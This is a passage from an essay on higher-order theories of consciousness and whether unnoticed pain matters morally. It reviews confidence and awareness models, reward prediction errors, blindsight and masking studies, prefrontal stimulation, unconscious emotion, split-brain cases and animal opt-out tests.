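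The first-order and second-order models also differ by degree. Fleming and Daw's second-order model includes a correlation between x and y that can take any value up to 1. At a correlation of 1, with equal noise, x and y are the same number and the second-order model becomes the first-order model. Just below 1, the system still makes an inference about itself but detects almost none of its errors. It would be odd if a being's suffering began to matter when this correlation dropped from 1 to 0.99.

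### Representing that something is there

Confidence is about whether an answer is right, whereas a higher-order theory of consciousness needs a representation of whether one is seeing anything at all. Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes a model with two levels above the sensory data. Perceptual states at the lower level represent what is there, such as an apple or an orange. An awareness state at the higher level varies only between "absent" and "present".

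In one of his simulations, each display is either blank or contains stripes that tilt left or right. The sensory data are two numbers, one for each tilt. On average, left-tilted stripes give 1.5 and 0.5, right-tilted stripes give 0.5 and 1.5, and a blank screen gives 0.5 and 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the readings on one trial are 1 and 0. Their relative likelihood is 0.78 under left tilt, 0.29 under right tilt and 0.78 under a blank screen. If "present" and "absent" are equally probable beforehand, as are the two tilts, the likelihood under "present" is the average of 0.78 and 0.29, or 0.535. The probability that something was present is then 0.535 / (0.535 + 0.78), or 0.41, so the model reports that it saw nothing. But if it has to guess the tilt, it chooses left with a probability of 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.29), or 0.73. If the readings are instead 1.5 and 1.5, the model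 reports a stimulus, with a probability of 0.62, but the two tilts are equally probable.

The dissociation resembles blindsight, in which patients guess correctly about things they deny seeing. In the model, a great many contents also fall under "present" and hardly any under "absent", so a report of "present" goes with a larger change in the perceptual states. Fleming thinks this may explain "ignition", the widespread surge of brain activity that accompanies reports of seeing and that workspace theorists attribute to broadcasting. He adds that broadcasting information about an apple would let a system report that there is an apple, but not that it is aware of one.

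The awareness state is less clearly higher-order. It sits above the perceptual states, but "animal" sits above "dog" and "cat" in much the same way, and "animal" is still about animals. "Present" could mean that there is something on the screen. Fleming's best evidence against this reading is a thought experiment in which someone in a dark room is told that there may have been a faint flash, and the activity in her early visual areas is the same whether her eyes are open or shut. With her eyes shut, she can be sure that she saw nothing, though there may well have been a flash. Her certainty is about her seeing, and it depends on information about the state of her eyes. To capture this, Fleming suggests adding a second dimension that represents whether anything could have been seen. This two-dimensional version is more plausibly higher-order than the one he simulates.

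Fleming uses the model to describe how people produce reports of awareness. On a stronger reading, consciousness depends on the same mechanism, but even then he says inference about the higher-order state "may not be sufficient" for consciousness. He also suspects that such states are rare, because a system would have to learn to separate whether it sees anything from what it might be seeing.

### How much the higher-order state contains

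Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, describe the mechanism proposed in Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring. It estimates how strong a first-order representation is and also whether it came from the outside world or from within, as mental imagery and neural noise do. They compare the task to that of a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake data and another learns to tell the fakes from real data. If the mechanism classifies internal noise as real, the person hallucinates. A judgement about where a representation came from is about the representation, so this state is almost certainly higher-order.

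By their count, the higher-order state has one dimension in Fleming's model (signal strength) and two in Lau's (strength and reality). It has more in Richard Brown's theory, because there it also carries the content of the first-order state. Fleming's suggested extension would add a second dimension to his model, but it would represent whether the senses are in a condition to detect anything, rather than whether a perception is real, as in Lau's.

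The number of dimensions in the higher-order state affects how a theory can explain the severity of pain. If that state represents only that something is present, it is the same for an itch and for agony, and whatever makes agony worse must lie in the first-order state. Fleming accepts that lower-order states contribute to experience. The higher-order state could then at most determine whether a pain counts. On Brown's theory, it would also represent how bad the pain is.

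Peters and Azimi Asrari add an account of how the brain might form a higher-order estimate of uncertainty. They suggest that it uses Bayes's rule twice. It first estimates the state of the world, and then estimates how uncertain that first estimate is. The second step combines a current reading of the noise with a learned expectation of how noisy such representations usually are:

p(uncertainty | reading) ∝ p(reading | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty).

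Suppose someone's brain has learned to expect a noise level of about 2 at the edge of her vision, on some arbitrary scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The current reading is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation, so the expectation counts four times as much as the reading. The combined estimate is (4 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.4. If the true level is 4, she will underestimate the noise and be too confident about what she sees there. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite a study by Winter and Peters which found that simple errors in expected noise could explain mismatches between how well people see in different parts of the visual field and how well they think they see.

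On this account, a system's errors about itself can persist after its current reading has improved. A system with a learned expectation of its own noise has something like a lasting estimate of itself, which seems closer to what people mean by self-knowledge. But Peters and Azimi Asrari count the momentary reading and the learned expectation each as a higher-order representation, so a system with only the momentary reading meets their definition. They also point out that researchers have hardly studied either one separately, because people's reports reflect the two combined.

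### Reward prediction errors

The simplest candidate for a higher-order representation comes from research on learning. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues against the common assumption that only sophisticated minds represent their own representations. His example is a signal that many animals use to learn which situations and actions lead to reward. In a standard form, it is

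δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the reward the system predicts from its present situation, s. The reward it receives is r, and V(s′) is the further reward it predicts from the next situation, s′. The number γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. Shea uses a simpler version in which the reward immediately follows an action, so the error is the actual reward minus the predicted one.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal in the dopamine neurons of monkeys' midbrains that behaves like δ. Suppose a squirt of juice is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and a monkey has learned that a light comes shortly before the juice.

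- Juice arrives without warning: 10 + 0 − 0 = +10.
- The light comes on unexpectedly: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9.
- Juice follows the light as predicted: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.
- The juice fails to arrive after the light: 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

The neurons fired more than usual in response to unannounced juice and to the light. They did not respond to juice that arrived on schedule, and they fired less than usual when expected juice failed to come. In the model, the error changes the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the missing juice lowers the value of the light from 10 to 9.

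Under Shea's test, a signal is metarepresentational if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a post on the blog Common Currencies that borrows his title, illustrates the test with a price tag. Saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer describes a representation but not its content, whereas saying that the price is lower than last week's describes the content. A reward prediction error signal passes the test because it is correct only if the prediction was wrong by the amount the signal indicates. It also works as an instruction to raise or lower the prediction in proportion to the error.

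There is good reason to prefer Shea's reading, on which the signal is about the prediction, to one on which it is only about juice, with a content such as "more juice than usual". Suppose the light has always led to 10 units of juice and the monkey, a slow learner, still predicts 4. When 10 units arrive, the error is +6. "More juice than usual" would be false, since 10 is the usual amount, yet the signal is working correctly. "The prediction was 6 too low" is true, and it explains why raising the prediction will help. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, similarly argue that prediction error signals in general lead to better predictions because they correctly indicate how wrong the last one was.

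In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor offers a different deflationary reading, arguing that prediction errors are evaluations, which differ from representations in what they do and in the standards that apply to them. An evaluation is roughly like a mark on an exam paper, which grades an answer without giving one. But Figdor still treats evaluations as being about something. If Figdor is right, a monkey's brain can assess its own predictions without representing them, and higher-order theorists would have to explain why representing a state is enough but assessing it is not.

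Peter Carruthers and David Williams allow for a simple kind of metacognition without attributing to animals thoughts about their own minds. In this "model-free" metacognition, learned values and feelings help to regulate thinking without any model of the mind. An animal might learn that looking again helps when a choice feels hard, without having a concept of being unsure. If so, one can accept Shea's argument and still deny that the monkey has a thought like "I am seeing a light", the kind of thought David Rosenthal's theory requires. That conclusion seems right, but it means that the important difference is between poorer and richer representations of oneself rather than between first-order and higher-order states.

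The argument extends beyond reward. According to predictive processing, an ambitious theory of the whole brain, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. Someone who wakes at night may see a sinister figure in the corner. When she turns on the light, the new input doesn't fit that interpretation, and errors rise through the hierarchy until her brain reinterprets the figure as a pile of clothes. Pain and Mann argue that if the brain works like this, all these errors are metarepresentations. Higher-order states would then occur one step from the retina, and throughout the processing that most people would call first-order perception. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose that dopamine, too, signals errors in sensory predictions in addition to tracking reward.

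### Precision

Predictive processing also relies on precision, the inverse of the noise that a system expects in a signal. Precise signals get more weight. If vision places a cup 10 centimetres away with a variance of 1, and touch places it 14 centimetres away with a variance of 4, weighting vision four times as heavily as touch gives the best estimate, 10.8 centimetres.

This calculation does not require a higher-order state. Evolution or learning could have fixed the weights at four to one, in which case nothing in the system needs to represent how noisy its vision is. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* draws a similar distinction. The study compares two models of how people judge whether they caused an event under different levels of sensory noise. Both can predict that noise affects these judgments, but one requires people to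 estimate their own sensory noise, while the other has them use cues that lower levels have already weighted. The paper concludes that noise affected the judgments without metacognition.

A system that does estimate its noise from moment to moment more plausibly has a higher-order state, because the estimate can be wrong and lead it to weight its senses badly. Even then, the estimate may not be about the system. Fog and cataracts both make vision noisy, and a state that registers only the total noise does not distinguish between them. If an animal responds to that state by waiting for the fog to clear, the state is plausibly about the fog. In Fleming and Daw's model, the variation in x likewise comes partly from the stimulus and partly from the nervous system. A stricter definition of a higher-order state could require a system to distinguish these two sources. That would exclude many simple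 circuits on principle, but it might also exclude a good deal of human confidence, since people often can't tell whether a faint sound was unclear or they weren't listening.

### From continuous to discrete codes

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, draws a different formal line and proposes that the brain has two forms of representation. A continuous system, which almost every animal that moves about shares in outline, handles perception and movement. It is good at filling gaps, so an animal that has watched predators running at 10 and 20 kilometres an hour can anticipate one running at 15. A discrete system handles separable symbols, which suit planning, logic and language. On this view, conscious access is the translation of continuous states into discrete symbols, together with a mapping back that keeps the symbols tied to perception and action. Yang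 predicts that when a stimulus becomes consciously accessible, graded similarities between patterns of neural activity will collapse into a few categories, and contrasts this with the predictions of higher-order theories.

This contrast, like the one between fine-grained and conceptual content, is about format, so it is independent of the distinction between first-order and higher-order states. An animal could sort everything it sees into categories without representing any of its own states, and another could track the noise in its own processing on a continuous scale without forming any symbols.

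The line between continuous and discrete processing is also less sharp than those words suggest. Yang calls the contrasts between the two systems idealized. Individual nerve impulses are all-or-none, but he treats this as a detail of how the brain carries continuous quantities. Whether a code counts as discrete therefore depends partly on the level of description. Yang also sets aside the question of why any processing is accompanied by experience. His model might explain what conscious access does, but showing that suffering depends on conscious access would require a further argument.

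### When simple systems cross the line

A formal boundary can be clear and still have trivial systems on its far side. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, rank systems by how they transform their inputs. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have internal states but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with their own activity. This hierarchy differs from that of higher-order theorists, who also talk of "orders", because none of its classes requires a representation of a representation. Kagan and colleagues place the classic on/off thermostat in Class I and a "Bang Bang" thermostat, which also only switches between on and off, in Class II. Presumably the second retains some trace of its earlier state. They warn that two systems with the same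 informational properties may still differ morally.

Shea's criterion for the boundary is equally easy to meet. In the passage quoted in the Common Currencies post, he notes that reward prediction errors occur in humans, other primates, rodents "and perhaps even insects". *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* adds that the principles of learning from prediction errors apply to artificial systems as well as to animals. A few lines of code can store a prediction, subtract it from a result and correct it by a tenth of the difference. If the stored number is a representation at all, Shea's account gives no obvious reason to deny that the difference is about the stored prediction.

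The argument for a moral boundary makes higher-order representation necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so this does not show that the code is conscious. But rats, perhaps bees, and short programs all meet the condition, so it excludes hardly anything. Anyone using it to argue that fish do not suffer would first have to show that fish don't learn from prediction errors of this kind.

The undemanding definition of a higher-order state also fails in the case that first made the line attractive. Muehlhauser suspects that his nervous system was already changing the way he ran during the five seconds before he noticed his sprained ankle. If predictive processing is even roughly right about movement, his nervous system did this by comparing predicted sensations with actual ones, which produced a stream of error signals about its own predictions. Those signals count as higher-order states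 under the undemanding definition, and they were present throughout the five seconds, so their arrival can't be what made the injury start to matter.

A defender can reply that only a representation of being in pain would make the pain conscious, and that an error signal about a prediction is not such a representation. This is fair, and Fleming's awareness state is closer to one. But Fleming designed his model to reproduce what people report when an experimenter asks what they saw. That is why the model separates the noticed from the unnoticed in humans, and it gives no independent reason to expect the same division in a fish.

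## Experiments on people who perceive or react without awareness

Ideally, researchers would test whether a first-order state can be conscious on its own by removing every state that represents it, leaving the first-order state intact, and checking whether the experience remains. Nobody can do this cleanly in a living brain, so neurologists and psychologists have studied people who respond accurately to things they say they did not see.

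### Blindsight

The best-known cases follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Patients say they are blind in part of the visual field, but some can guess what is there much better than chance. This ability is called blindsight.

Researchers have learned most from a patient called GY, who lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips reviews the tests in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. GY says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright patch in his blind field, about as large as a thumbnail looks at arm's length, he consistently denied seeing it. But Kentridge and colleagues found that he could often say which of two 600-millisecond intervals had contained a flashing black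 circle, even when he reported no awareness of it. In some conditions, he can judge which way something is moving with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. An earlier patient, DB, reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field but could tell an X from an O there.

A higher-order theorist can say that GY's brain represents the moving object but does not represent him as seeing it. But Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist who defends a first-order theory, thinks that seeing requires later visual areas to send signals back to the primary visual cortex. GY's injury destroyed most of the tissue that would receive those signals. On his view, even if GY sees nothing on his right, the cause may be damage to his first-order processing. Blindsight would then show that people can respond accurately without awareness, but not that they are unaware because they lack a higher-order state.

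Phillips doubts that these patients lack awareness at all. He thinks they have severely degraded conscious vision and are very reluctant to call it seeing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, shows how a patient could seem blind on one test and do well on another without the signal having to be unconscious. Suppose a stimulus produces a signal that averages 2, a blank screen produces one that averages 0, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A very cautious patient who says "I see something" only when the signal exceeds 4 will say it on about 2 per cent of the trials with a stimulus, and will seem blind. But if he has to choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right about 92 per cent of the time.

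One objection comes from work by Azzopardi and Cowey, who found that GY chose between intervals more accurately than his yes-or-no answers predicted. Caution alone would not produce this gap, because the prediction already corrects for a high threshold. Phillips answers that GY's threshold for stationary stimuli is also unstable. If the cautious man's threshold varied with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between the two averages, estimated from his yes-or-no answers, would be about 1.4 instead of 2, but his choices between intervals would be as accurate as before.

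Studies that changed how patients report their experience support Phillips more directly. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the usual pattern of blindsight in a patient called GR. They then used a more detailed method of collecting reports and concluded that GR's vision was conscious but degraded. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026), a review, describes studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose among "no experience", "weak experience", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". The review does not rule out genuine blindsight. Some patients say they feel that something moved even though they did not see it, and such a patient might choose "weak experience" because none of the other answers fits.

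Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, grant that Phillips can explain some of the studies and that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli. But they maintain that a patient's awareness can be clearly worse than their visual sensitivity would suggest, and that a change in someone's threshold may be a change in perception and not only in how they answer. This is easier to defend than the textbook claim that GY discriminates stimuli without any awareness. Testing it requires comparing conditions in which people perform equally well but report different amounts of awareness.

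### The same accuracy with different reports

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham describe an experiment in which healthy people identified shapes equally well under two conditions but reported seeing them more often in one. A square or a diamond appeared briefly, followed by a second figure that fitted around its outline and made it harder to see. Participants said which shape it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed. This kind of masking can be strongest at intermediate delays between the two figures, so people can be equally accurate after a short delay and a longer one. At one such pair of delays, participants reported seeing the shape more often after the longer delay. Brain scans linked that condition to greater activity in area 46, towards the side of the prefrontal cortex.

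If the result is what it seems, awareness can vary while the ability to discriminate stays the same. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) quotes a more dramatic example from Lau and Passingham, in which some blindsight patients score above 80 per cent while believing they are guessing.

Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the masking experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*. The difference between the delays disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative choice designed to remove response bias, and also when they varied the criterion for claiming awareness. When they used confidence ratings to derive bias-free measures of both performance and awareness, they found no sign of any kind of blindsight. They concluded that participants had changed how readily they said "seen".

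FORRT's replication database entry, *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, nevertheless lists a successful replication by Maniscalco and Lau. The two verdicts are compatible because the dispute is about what a report of "seen" measures. People may reliably say "seen" more often at one delay than at another, and the reason may still be response bias.

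Even a perfect replication would not be enough to establish higher-order theories, because equal accuracy does not show that the first-order states were the same. Early and late masks interrupt visual processing at different stages, so they could produce different first-order states that lead to the same number of correct answers. A first-order theorist could then attribute the difference in awareness to the difference between those states.

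Unreported perceptions can also involve later stages of vision. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021) describes an experiment with masked pictures of faces and houses. Among people who said they could not see the pictures, those who guessed the category better also had more information about it in later visual areas, including areas that specialize in faces and places. The correlation was about 0.38 after the researchers adjusted for differences in mask strength. They found no such correlation in the primary visual cortex. A representation in later visual areas can thus be accurate and useful to a person who doesn't report seeing anything.

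### Damage and stimulation in the prefrontal cortex

Many higher-order theorists expect to find the relevant higher-order states in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. If they are right, damage there should be able to impair awareness without reducing accuracy.

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014) compares seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex to eleven with temporal lobe damage and nineteen healthy people. All did a visual task and a memory task and rated their confidence after each answer. The prefrontal patients were as accurate as the others and, on average, as confident. But on the visual task, their confidence ratings distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well. On the memory task, their ratings did this as well as normal, which suggests that the brain does not rely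 on one general system to monitor everything it does.

This is good evidence that metacognition can fail without a drop in performance. It is much weaker evidence about consciousness, because the patients did not say that they had stopped seeing, and their average confidence was normal. They had become worse at judging their own perceptions, which would count as a loss of experience only if that kind of judgement constitutes awareness.

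Magnetic stimulation ought to provide a stricter test, since researchers can compare the same brain with and without interference. In 2010 Rounis and colleagues applied rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes area 46, and reported that this impaired people's metacognition about a visual task without changing their accuracy. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat the finding in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. They first stimulated different sites in different groups, adding an active control site, and found no impairment. They then tested each participant under more than one condition, which removes differences between groups, and again found no impairment.

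Some of the original researchers criticized this attempt, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues rejected the criticisms in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018). Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020) reports that the lateral prefrontal cortex does play a causal role when people judge how well they have perceived faces. Participants received 20 seconds of stimulation there or at a control site that handles touch, then judged the orientation or emotion of faces shown for about 17 milliseconds.

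Researchers also disagree about where in the prefrontal cortex to look. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* (2021) reports that stimulating one prefrontal area changed how people judged decisions they had not yet made, so they took on perceptual decisions they then got wrong. It also cites an experiment in which stimulation near the front of the brain altered confidence but stimulation of area 46 did not. This is a problem for the view that the activity Lau and Passingham found in area 46 is the source of awareness. Martin, Lane and Hsu called the causal evidence inconsistent when they registered plans for a further test in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022).

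A first-order theorist can accept these effects. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, thinks that people can experience more than they can access. He can agree that prefrontal interference makes people less certain, because on his view they may still have the visual experience but be less able to use or describe it. The experiments measure certainty, and he and his opponents disagree about how certainty is related to experience.

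### Experience without a matching signal

Higher-order theorists also look for the reverse of blindsight, an experience that first-order processing seems too weak to support. Lau and Brown's *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* offers three kinds of example, the most vivid of which is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with the syndrome have detailed visual hallucinations, often of faces or geometrical patterns, but usually know that these are unreal. In the rare form, patients have damage to the primary visual cortex. If conscious vision depends on signals returning to that area, as Lamme holds and Block has been inclined to agree, these patients should not have such experiences.

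In the second example, Rahnev and colleagues studied attention by showing people striped patterns. They used stronger contrast in the places people were not attending to, so that sensitivity was the same everywhere. Participants said they saw a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. In another task they rated the unattended patterns as more visible, although they were no better at telling which way the stripes tilted. Lau and Brown call this inflation.

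Suppose a person is attending to one place and not to another. The signal from a blank averages 0 in both places, and the signal from a pattern averages 1 in the attended place and 2 in the unattended one. The signals have a standard deviation of 1 in the attended place and 2 in the unattended one. Her sensitivity is the same in both, since the averages for blanks and patterns are one standard deviation apart in each. If she says "seen" whenever a signal exceeds 1.5, she will report seeing 31 per cent of the attended patterns and 60 per cent of the unattended ones. She will also report seeing a pattern on 7 per cent of the attended blanks and 23 per cent of the unattended ones. Some higher-order theorists attribute inflation to the use of a single threshold in places where the noise differs.

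Critics can say that only her reports have changed, not her experience. Lau and Brown reply that people both detected more patterns and rated them as more visible, and that researchers normally accept this kind of evidence. Rahnev and colleagues also tried to discourage bias by telling participants after each trial whether they were right. The reply has some force, but a shifted threshold could also produce higher visibility ratings. *How to get rich from inflation* argues that the effect fits several interpretations and that there are only weak reasons to prefer one. It provisionally favours the view that experience at the edge of attention is rich but is an unreliable guide to the world.

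Lau and Brown's last example is ordinary peripheral vision, which seems colourful and detailed to many people even though the eye collects little detail there. They admit this is their least decisive case. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) reviews later evidence that people use looser standards for detecting things in the periphery, including a driving simulation in which participants were too ready to report the colour of pedestrians' clothes.

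All three examples depend on where Lau and Brown locate first-order representations. They use the term for activity in early sensory areas, so they count the representation as missing when that activity is missing, even if the brain represents the same content at a later stage. But a late representation of a face is still first-order. A Charles Bonnet patient may have a first-order representation of a face outside the primary visual cortex, though it is false because there is no face. If so, the case is a problem for Lamme's theory about feedback to that area, but not for first-order theories in general.

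### Direct tests of the theories

A joint project is now testing theories held by researchers with opposing views, including Block and Lau. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes the project, which tests Lamme's theory against Lau's and Richard Brown's. One experiment tests whether people see more in the periphery than activity in the visual cortex would predict. Another uses slow changes to pictures, which viewers often miss, to test whether prefrontal activity tracks conscious perception once researchers account for what people do after perceiving something. In February 2025, Block said the peripheral effect was real. Biyu He, who directs the project, described the early behavioural results as weakly supporting higher-order theory but inconclusive, and said the brain imaging was still under way.

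A separate project compares higher-order theories with one another. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) describes a plan to hypnotize people into seeing a red apple as green, then look for a change in the higher-order state while the ordinary visual information stays the same. If the experience followed the higher-order state, that would support theories on which the higher-order state contains the whole content of an experience. If researchers could ever do the same with pain, they would learn whether severe pain needs a severe first-order signal.

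A larger experiment has already produced indirectly relevant results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people, testing workspace theory against a theory that ties consciousness to how a system integrates information. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, but the researchers did not find the second burst. They also did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the rival theory predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that, among higher-order theories, only those on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see share the prefrontal prediction. The result does not count against a theory on which the prefrontal cortex only makes content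 from elsewhere conscious.

### Feelings that people do not report

For ethics, whether states with positive or negative valence can occur without a person's awareness matters more than whether people can process a striped pattern without noticing it, because failing to notice a pattern harms nobody. Fewer experiments have studied valenced states than perception of this kind.

The best known of these experiments are by Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005). Participants classified photographs of neutral faces as male or female. Before each photograph, a happy or angry face appeared for about a sixtieth of a second, too briefly to notice. Participants then rated their mood, and poured and drank a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, after taking a sip, thirsty participants were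 willing to pay about twice as much for the drink if the hidden faces had been happy. Mood ratings did not change in either experiment.

Winkielman and Berridge take this as evidence for unconscious emotion in a strong sense. They claim that participants did not feel the good mood itself, which goes further than the common case of not knowing what caused a mood. If they are right, positive and negative valence can guide behaviour without being felt, and someone who thinks that only conscious suffering matters would have to ignore some negative reactions that affect what a person does.

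The evidence that people did not feel their reaction to the faces is weaker than the evidence that they did not see the faces. A slight pleasure might be too small to change someone's answer on a mood questionnaire but large enough to change how much she pours. The faces might also have made the drink more tempting without producing pleasure or displeasure. Berridge's own work on animals separates wanting a reward from liking it, and drinking more could reflect wanting alone. Reactions to mildly cheerful or hostile faces also provide little evidence about severe pain, which normally takes over a person's attention.

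Research on emotional faces in blindsight gives mixed support to the idea of unconscious affect. In some experiments, GY could distinguish emotional expressions in his blind field. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* (2020) reports a failed attempt to produce a similar ability in people with undamaged brains. This failure is a reason not to assume that emotional information easily guides people without their knowledge, but it does not refute the drinking study, which measured what people consumed rather than whether they could identify an expression.

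Theorists who agreed about the data would also describe the thirsty participants differently. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* contrasts several theories on this point. In Jesse Prinz's theory, a representation is felt only when it concerns basic features, such as colours or shapes, and the person attends to it. A workspace theorist would ask whether the reaction spread widely through the brain, and a higher-order theorist would ask whether the participant represented herself as having the reaction. The drinking study measured none of this directly.

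### When a missing report is not a missing experience

Every experiment so far depends on what people say or indicate about themselves. To answer "Did you see it?" or "How do you feel?", someone has to judge her own state and decide whether it meets the standard for saying yes, which is itself a higher-order process. If she says no, the first-order state may have been unfelt, or she may have felt it without the judging process picking it up, and her answer doesn't show which. Researchers can rely on eye movements or brain activity instead, but they learned which movements and activity go with awareness by asking people.

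In a published debate about unconscious perception, Phillips and Block discuss a version of this difficulty called the problem of the criterion. A person who can discriminate a stimulus but denies seeing it may have seen it and set a high standard for saying so. One response is to ignore what people say and call a perception unconscious only if they discriminate at chance. But then no accurate guess can count as unconscious, which makes blindsight impossible by definition. The other response is to trust people's denials, which assumes that their judgements reflect every experience they have. Better statistics can correct for a high standard, as Balsdon and Azzopardi tried to do, but cannot detect an experience that had no effect on the judgement.

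Inattentive people are probably the closest experimental match for the footballer who did not notice his sprained ankle. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five experiments, with more than 25,000 participants, in which something unexpected appeared while people were busy with another task. Many said they had not noticed anything. As a group, these people could still report some of its features better than chance, and their answers showed a bias towards denying that they had noticed, so some of them probably saw more than they admitted. The footballer might likewise have felt a faint pain that he would not have called pain, and the same methods could in principle test this in people with harmless injuries. The experiments do not show that he felt it, because unconscious perception would also let people guess features better than chance.

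Block's argument goes further than the idea of a cautious threshold. It starts from a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, in which people glimpsed three rows of four letters. They could name only about four of the twelve. But if a tone just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name at least three letters from that row, whichever row it was. They must therefore have briefly kept information about most of the letters. People also say they saw all the letters. Block concludes that they consciously experienced more letters than they could report, so that experience "overflows" access.

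Block's opponents accept that the information was there but deny that all of it was conscious. Perhaps people saw clearly that there were letters everywhere, and the tone then made the details of one row conscious. A study by Bronfman and colleagues seemed to support Block, because people could judge how varied the colours were in rows of letters they had not been told to attend to. Ward and colleagues then found that people could do this while failing to notice changes to the individual colours, which suggests that a conscious summary can come from unconscious details. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017) add that participants in both studies had to judge the colours on every trial, so they probably gave the colours some attention. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025) addresses the same dispute by examining how well people can judge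 the accuracy of these fleeting memories.

The overflow argument would not by itself refute higher-order theory, because someone could have a higher-order representation of each letter and forget it as quickly as the letter. But the argument does weaken the inference from "he couldn't report it" to "he didn't experience it", and the moral reading of the ankle case relies on that inference. A player who experienced the pain in his ankle but forgot it before he could think about it would have suffered a little, though he would sincerely deny it.

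Split-brain patients may have a whole stream of experience that goes unreported. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and it receives what appears to the right of where they are looking. When Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed patients a picture on the left, the patients often said they had seen nothing, while their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out the matching object. Sperry also found that patients might blush or giggle at a nude picture on that side without being able to say why.

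The silent hemisphere probably saw the picture, even though the speaking hemisphere did not. But the case does not show that first-order states can be conscious on their own. Although the silent hemisphere cannot speak, it is large and complex and may well represent its own states, so a higher-order theorist can accept that it is conscious. The division between the hemispheres may also be less complete than the early experiments suggested. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view and roughly where, but could not compare things on opposite sides of the visual field.

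Muehlhauser considers the more general possibility of hidden qualia, experiences that occur in a person's brain but are inaccessible to the part that talks and remembers. For example, he says that some part of his brain may have felt the sprained ankle before he did. A split-brain patient can at least answer questions with the left hand, but the individual circuits of an undivided brain have no comparable way to respond. Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene, two workspace theorists, regard experience without access as an untestable hypothesis, but its advocates can still argue for it indirectly. If the best theory of the experiences people report implied that those experiences depend only on a certain kind of sensory activity, and the same activity occurred in Muehlhauser's brain before he noticed his ankle, that would be some reason to think the injury already hurt. Whether anyone could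 establish such a theory using reports alone is a further question, and David Papineau thinks that in some of these cases there is no fact about whether the person had an experience.

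## Experiments on whether animals monitor their own minds

If a pain counts morally only when the mind also represents it, then an animal's pain counts only if the animal can represent its own states. Unlike people, other animals can't tell researchers whether they saw something, so psychologists have looked for behavior that would amount to answering "I don't know".

### Declining a test

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the usual method, the opt-out test. An animal can attempt a problem and earn a large reward if it succeeds, or skip the problem and take a smaller, guaranteed reward. After many hundreds of trials, monkeys and a few other species learn to attempt the easy problems and skip the hard ones.

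An animal could decline difficult tests just because it has learned which problems rarely earn a reward. Researchers therefore force it to take the test on some trials and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the tests it chooses to take. Suppose a monkey must pick which of four pictures it saw a minute ago. It remembers the picture on half of the trials and guesses on the rest, so it gets 62.5 per cent of the forced tests right. If it declines at random, it will also get 62.5 per cent of the tests it accepts right. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get all the tests it accepts right. If a correct answer is worth 10 and declining is worth 5, the monkey also gains more by declining when it has forgotten, because a guess is worth only 2.5 on average.

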